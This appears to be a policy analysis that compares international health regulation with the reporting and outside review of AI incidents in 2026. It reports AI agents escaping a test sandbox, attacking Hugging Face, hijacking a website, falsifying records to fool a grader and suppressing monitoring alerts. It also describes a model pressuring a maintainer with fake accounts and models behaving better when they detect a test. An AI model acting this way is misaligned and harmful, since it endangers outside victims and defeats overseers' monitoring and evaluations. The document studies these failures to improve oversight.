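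Travel restrictions are the clearest example, because lack of money cannot explain them. Canada spoke in favour of the amendments in 2024, two years before it imposed blanket restrictions over Ebola. It may have believed that Article 43 allowed the restrictions, but that article sets up no body that could have ruled on this.

Neither theory fits every case. When governments did not answer verification requests on time in 2025, their offices may have been overworked or they may have had something to hide. The evidence for penalties is also indirect, because WHO has never had the power to impose any. A penalty could even have led a government to hide an outbreak more carefully.

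The 2024 amendments mainly address cases where governments failed to comply because they lacked the means or the rules were unclear. If governments fund the amendments, laboratories and detection should improve. But there is little reason to expect a government that wants to hide data or close its border to act differently.

A third option, besides help and punishment, is to make a benefit depend on compliance. The meningitis vaccine scheme worked this way. Losing something valuable deters governments much as a fine does, and they may accept such a condition more easily. It works only if the benefit is worth having and the organisers are prepared to withhold it. Withholding vaccine from people because their government lied would be cruel, so in health the method suits money and technical cooperation better than medicine.

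### Opt-out and exit in an AI agreement

Despite the rejections, the amended text still covered 93% of States Parties. A similar figure for an AI agreement could mean very little, because the absence of the United States alone would exclude most of the leading developers. Negotiators should measure coverage by the share of frontier developers or computing power inside the agreement, and could have the agreement take effect only once that share is high enough.

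An opt-out procedure would bring states in quickly, including those whose parliaments would never vote on the rules, but it would not stop a government that has changed its mind from backing out. The United States went from supporting the amendments to rejecting them in about 13 months, with an election in between. A commitment that Congress had written into domestic law would be harder to drop, but also much harder to obtain. The Austrian and Czech rejections point to a smaller problem that is easier to fix. An AI agreement with a short opt-out period should let a willing government apply the rules provisionally while its parliament completes the approval process.

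The health amendments contained no penalties, and the United States still rejected them. This does not prove that penalties are harmless, since they might have driven away more states. But negotiators who leave out penalties to keep a leading power in an agreement may gain little if its government objects to international oversight in principle, and the remaining states are then bound by a weaker text.

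A leading power is more likely to stay in an agreement if it would lose something by leaving. Members could share incident reports and testing methods only with one another, or recognise one another's safety audits so that a company needs only one audit to sell in all their markets. Unlike the Regulations, the agreement should also state clearly how much notice a state must give before leaving and whether it must still report incidents that occurred before it left.

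A country's exit from an agreement also matters less where companies have duties of their own. An American developer that sells a model in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act or risk a fine, whatever the US government has signed. WHO has no comparable leverage over a government that leaves. The EU's leverage lasts only while the European market is worth more to the developer than avoiding the rules, and it does not extend to a model that a company uses only inside the United States.

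## How AI incidents were reported in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) California's law on AI incidents had been in force for six months, but a state official said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report. The public learned about it because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI then announced that its agents were responsible.

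### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable models must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

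California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

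Under the law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, though a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) counts it from the incident itself. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, according to Arnold and Llerena.

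| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | Injury, death, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
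| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU and California both treat reports as confidential. California exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish a yearly summary without company names. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

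None of these laws requires a government to warn another country. An American company must report to regulators in Brussels about a model it sells in Europe, but this duty falls on the company, not on a government. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU members to share confidential information with foreign governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but the article doesn't require them to. The laws also don't require a developer to tell the victims of an incident.

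### Eight weeks from first sign to disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of their safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

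The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking evaluation; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
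| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI told the victim the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. Slow detection accounted for most of the eight weeks between 26 May and 21 July, as it did for most of the delay in Congo's Ebola epidemic. But OpenAI had far better means of detection than Congo and missed several warnings. If it had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, or kept it closed after 5 July, it would probably have prevented the attack.

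OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in use in late May. National officials may similarly not have known about or understood what local officials had seen in Wuhan.

A deadline that starts with discovery is therefore hard to apply. Under California's law, had it covered these events, OpenAI's report would have been due around 10 June if discovery occurred when its team saw the activity in late May, but on 4 August if discovery required someone to connect the agents to Hugging Face. A law could avoid this ambiguity by treating a company as knowing whatever any of its security or research staff know.

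OpenAI's first announcement gave its own monitoring too much credit. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert did flag the activity on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion, without knowing whose model was behind it. A week later OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

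OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Why California's law did not apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied.

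KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion is closer to the text, which covers tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

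Some of the missing evidence appeared two weeks after the hearing. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed an automated grader would read those records. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. This strengthens the case that deception occurred, but nobody outside OpenAI could have been expected to know it when the state first considered the question. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are supposed to produce such information, so a law should not make the duty to report depend on already having it.

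The decision chart in the Regulations handles uncertainty better than California's category for deceptive models. The chart requires a report when two of its four questions are answered yes, while California's category requires every condition to be met. An AI version of the chart could have four criteria: the event was unexpected, it affected someone outside the company, a safeguard failed, and the model showed a dangerous ability. The attack on Hugging Face would have met all four.

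Broader criteria would bring in more reports, including some trivial ones. In the exercise with fictitious outbreaks, national focal points also tended to report too much. But the number of reports should be manageable. If six large developers each reported 80 incidents a year, regulators would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week. Each initial report could be a single page.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so no agency had to interpret it. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

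The European rules fit the event more closely, because the code of practice lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report. If the five-day limit applied from 20 July, a report was due by 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before their release, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, because it was already on sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could argue that it never meant its agents to leave the laboratory.

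The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

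Their findings changed the public account of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many could already produce the required answer but expected the grader to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI made a similar point in its August report.

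OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity its team had seen in May and the alert of 19 July. METR also agreed not to examine the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the report was good but left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

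OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR said that, apart from the cases it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data after they complained of gaps, and invited them back twice.

METR also faced pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Unlike the WHO officials who praised China in January 2020, METR told its readers about this pressure. It acknowledged that the pressure had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

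A regulator that could demand documents would not need the company's goodwill. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests a shorter first investigation, so that the public gets the basic facts quickly.

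A fixed deadline for that first investigation would have helped in July. Executives at other AI companies soon demanded details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. The company had still not disclosed some matters, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

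### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The other incident took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and said no harm had resulted.

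The institute also replayed the scenario to see whether the model had misunderstood the situation. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The British government did not have to rely on a company to report this incident, because its own institute was running the test. But the institute had chosen to leave internet access on, so it was partly investigating its own decision, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. A third party with no role in the test would have been better placed to judge whether the precautions were adequate.

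Britain has no law that requires AI companies to report such incidents. California's law probably did not apply either, because the incident injured nobody and the model deceived a stranger, whereas the law's category for deceptive models covers deception of the developer. This gap is odd, because a member of the public has fewer defences against a deceptive model than the company that built it does.

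### California's lawsuit

OpenAI's agents had at least one outside victim besides Hugging Face. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that they had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. In August, 15 American states demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month.

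California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the state did not need to show that OpenAI had failed to file an incident report.

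California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. How much that matters depends on what the state counted. Xinhua describes the incidents as cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, while Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) describes them as escapes from containment. Many could have been minor, and the 27 may have included the worst.

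Even so, the figures suggest that an investigator with legal powers can obtain much information that is not disclosed voluntarily. WHO had no such powers when it sought records from China and Tanzania.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. Bonta's complaint cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it: its October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models.

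OpenAI's objection resembles South Africa's objection to the Omicron travel bans, but South Africa had only detected a virus, while OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A state has good reason to penalise unsafe testing even if the developer later describes it honestly. But such penalties may lead other developers to write less down, or to publish less of what they write.

The lawsuit also makes silence more expensive, because the gap between 27 and 80 is itself part of the accusation. The fines could be small or enormous. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. One violation for each of 80 incidents would come to

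80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The sum could be far larger if a court counted each misled user as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices, and it wants court orders that would change how the company works. These remedies could matter more than the fines.

### Sending warnings across borders

The German website illustrates why governments need a way to warn one another. Even if a Californian agency had known about the hijacking in May, no AI law would have required it to tell Germany. Arnold and Llerena propose that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents, using the confidentiality agreements that the EU's Act allows. They also want American states to share more of what they learn with the federal government, although some state laws restrict this.

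A stronger version would make the warning compulsory. Each participating government could name an office equivalent to the national focal point. A developer would send the office in its home country a short notice stating the model involved, the dates, the outside systems affected and whether the agents were still active. That office would have 24 hours to forward the notice to every country where those systems were located.

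The first notice does not need technical details, which security officials could reasonably worry might teach attackers how to repeat the incident. On 6 July OpenAI privately told the maker of its internal software service about a flaw that agents had exploited, so that the maker could fix it. Governments could likewise warn affected countries first and share the technical evidence once the flaw is fixed.

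Trade secrets pose a similar problem and have a similar answer. Rivalry between governments is harder to deal with, because a country may not trust a competitor with news of its leading company's failures. The channel could start among allies and still be useful, but it would then miss incidents at developers elsewhere. A home government might also hold back a report to protect its industry. Developers could reduce that risk by notifying the affected country directly at the same time as their home government.

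Outside reports should have a formal role too. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. In a comparable situation, WHO could have sent a verification request. If an AI authority had asked every frontier developer on 16 July whether its agents had accessed Hugging Face that week, and required an answer within 24 hours, OpenAI might have found the connection by 17 July instead of 20 July. Finding it earlier could have mattered because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's own research network on 19 July.

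California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the others. The office should have to send any credible outside report to the developer involved and ask for a response. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the office would need to screen them first. Developers might also respond with a quick denial, as Tanzania did in 2019, so they should have to say which records they searched.

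### Protecting those who report

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed a containment failure within days.

Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every developer to file a regular report, even if it has nothing to declare. A company that hid an incident would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing. California's quarterly summaries could serve this purpose if the law required them to list incidents as well as assessments. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would work for minor events, but not for an attack on another company,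 because the victim needs to know who was responsible.

Companies that report incidents promptly should also pay less than those that conceal them, for the reason shown by the earlier example of a government hiding an outbreak. One way to do this is to bar the state from using a prompt notice as evidence when it seeks a fine, but let it prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Victims should keep their right to compensation. Critics may still fear that a company will test recklessly and then report quickly to escape punishment, so the protection should cover only the notice, not the conduct it describes.

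The protection should also apply to each incident separately. OpenAI's quick announcement on 21 July would have earned it some credit for the Hugging Face attack, but should not have earned it any for the German website or for the incidents that investigators learned of later.

Employees need separate protection, because they may know about an incident before any manager decides to report it. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and mainly when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May might have met neither condition. The law should protect any employee, contractor or outside researcher who reports an incident in good faith, even if the incident turns out to be below the threshold.

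## AI developers' safety claims and outside review

Researchers could compare more than 100 self-assessments by states with an outside team's scores from the same year. No such record exists for AI developers, so nobody can yet say whether they describe themselves more honestly than governments did. The evidence consists of studies comparing companies' documents with their promises, and a few cases in which a developer and an outsider examined the same model. The studies mostly measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they do.

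### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models by simulating attacks and misuse (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole group settled the rest.

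The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the text. If so, a high score does not show that signing changed anything.

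A zero in this study means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept the others quietly. The protection of model weights is the hardest case. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, but a company has good reason to keep details of its defences secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft nonetheless each documented two of the three measures, so the other companies could probably have said more than they did. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because five companies with at most two points each out of three cannot bring the average above 21%.)

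Eight of the companies also received full marks on four indicators that did not apply to them. These indicators concerned watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and the eight companies made no models that produce either. Leaving the four indicators out for these companies would lower the overall average to about 50%.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil each part. The annual self-assessment by states under the International Health Regulations serves much the same purpose.

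### The frameworks promised in Seoul

This problem applies only partly to the 2024 Seoul commitments, because one of the promises was to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. Only 60% had published, whereas 97% of states returned their self-assessments for 2025. But WHO sends states a standard form, and no institution collects the companies' frameworks.

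*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding and come from industries with decades of practice. What AI companies have already promised is a more realistic standard. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median.

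The study graded only what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework, or score badly while running careful checks it had not described. The detailed findings are more useful than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which would make it hard to show that a company had broken a commitment. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

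California can fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework. That makes written promises more credible, but it also encourages vague ones, because a company that promises to pause at a measurable threshold takes on a legal risk that a company with looser wording avoids. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum content for the frameworks.

### Who examines the developers

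Outside reviewers work under very different terms, as three arrangements from 2026 show.

| | UK AI Security Institute, test of Claude Mythos 5 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Auditors under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, with cybersecurity safeguards off | Selected transcripts and agents' messages, over six days | Not yet known |
| Who sets the scope | The institute | OpenAI set the period and excluded some subjects | Not yet known |
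| Who pays | British government | METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models | The companies hire the auditors |
| Who controls publication | The institute published its own findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

The British institute (AISI) has the most independence of the three. It studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its influence therefore depends largely on their cooperation, much as WHO's evaluators depend on an invitation. In the United States, Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with agreements that gave a government institute direct access to their models for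 risk assessments.

The public sometimes learns of outside evaluators' results through the developer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report released with the model, covers a METR report on the model's capabilities. Most readers will look for the findings there, but the developer chooses their context unless the evaluator publishes its full report separately.

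The six companies in the White House Accord are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, in January. The auditors will therefore start before the companies have agreed what the controls should achieve. Auditors who want a company to rehire them also have a reason to be lenient. A common fund that paid auditors and assigned them to companies would weaken that incentive.

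Even preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its first report was incomplete, but there is no sign that anyone meant to hide the fourth incident. States' self-assessments could also be wrong without any intent to mislead.

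Outside evaluators need checking too. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, after a set-up mistake connected the models to the open internet. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Evaluators have to run an AI model to test its hacking ability, which creates a danger that WHO's visiting teams don't pose when they review a laboratory's paperwork.

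### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

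The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

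The public facts are not enough to determine who is right. An employee speaking to an approved evaluator can break a legitimate confidentiality rule, but a company can also use such a rule to punish frankness. In either case, other employees may now tell METR less because they do not know what they are allowed to say. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. In January 2020, WHO officials similarly worried that pressing for data might get Chinese scientists into trouble.

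OpenAI and METR could remove some of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what staff may share and with whom. Employees could not then lose their jobs for sharing what the terms allow, and they would have less ground for complaint if they broke the terms. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Monitors with their own access to records would depend less on any one employee's willingness to talk.

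### Two examinations of the same model

The closest AI equivalent to a state's paired scores comes from the British test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI published its own analysis the same day and says that Anthropic worked independently (AISI, 2026).

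Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Improved training should also make a model safer in ordinary use, whereas awareness might only make it look safer during a test.

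This agreement on the facts is weak evidence that developers report honestly in general. AISI had already made the incident public in August, so Anthropic could hardly have denied it, and both analyses started from the same runs. A better test would compare a developer's claim from before release with the findings of an outsider who had not seen that claim.

Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 look at first like such a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure as 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

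But the two organisations were counting different things. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted a transcript only if the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. A model can suspect a test much more often than it acts on the suspicion, so both figures could be accurate. States' own scores differed from outside scores partly because they, too, measured different things. Neither the incident analyses nor these two figures provide a sound numerical comparison of a developer's claim with an outsider's.

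### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently in a test than in its next task, whereas a country's health capacities can't change that quickly. A government may make superficial improvements before evaluators arrive, but it can't set up a national laboratory just for their visit.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, so the typical effect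 may be smaller.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The decisions arose in long tasks when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, which makes test results harder to interpret. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose of the test or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a test for a hacking contest may ignore a restriction that it would follow in real use.

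The two experiments are compatible. In the added sentence, peralice told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that a benchmark existed, so the sentence may have worked mainly by revealing the benchmark's purpose. Together, the experiments suggest that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so no standard correction would work.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that a model cheats in 34% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations and in 10% of real tasks. An evaluator would then measure

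(0.96 × 7%) + (0.04 × 34%) ≈ 8%,

while the rate in real use would be

(0.10 × 7%) + (0.90 × 34%) ≈ 31%.

The example combines results from separate experiments with an invented figure for real-world use, so it shows only how far apart the two rates could be.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can also do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and found similar results in models from other companies. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks nothing is real. Hsu and Arnesen's results mean that this rule will produce some false alarms. It is still the safer choice, because a false alarm only requires further testing,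 while a missed warning could lead to an attack on someone outside the laboratory.

Good behaviour in a test should count for less unless the developer can show that it continues in real use. OpenAI has begun to track directly how behaviour differs between the two. Outside evaluators could do the same only if the company gave them records of real use with users' private information removed. An easier step is to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and publish both results. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested without estimating how much this changed its behaviour.

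The problem also affects developers outside the voluntary schemes. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

### Grading reviews by what they can see

All six companies could hire auditors by the deadline and still show them very little. A scale of levels for outside review, modelled on WHO's SPAR form, would show the difference:

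| Level | What the developer must be able to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named outside reviewer has a contract |
| 2 | Published terms state the reviewer's access, payment and limits |
| 3 | The reviewer chooses which tests to run and which records to read |
| 4 | The reviewer can publish without approval, apart from a short delay for details that would help attackers |
| 5 | The reviewer has returned without notice and checked that earlier problems are fixed |

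As with SPAR, a developer would have to meet each level before claiming the next. A developer would reach level 1 by hiring an auditor. METR's investigation at OpenAI would reach level 2 because METR disclosed its terms, but no higher because OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine.

Any average would still depend on who volunteers, as it did with WHO's outside evaluations. The AI companies most involved in safety work seem more willing to take part. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. All six signatories of the 2026 accord are American. Results from such a group are weak evidence about other developers, so whoever publishes them should also list the developers that nobody has reviewed.

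High marks have not prevented serious incidents. OpenAI came first in the White House study and met all three of its indicators on red-teaming. About a year and a half after the study period, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The indicators showed that OpenAI tested its models for such dangers, but not whether it ran the tests safely. Anthropic wrote the highest-scoring framework, yet its Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the British case. Likewise, the United States ranked first for health security in 2019, but the ranking was a poor guide to how the country would cope with COVID-19.

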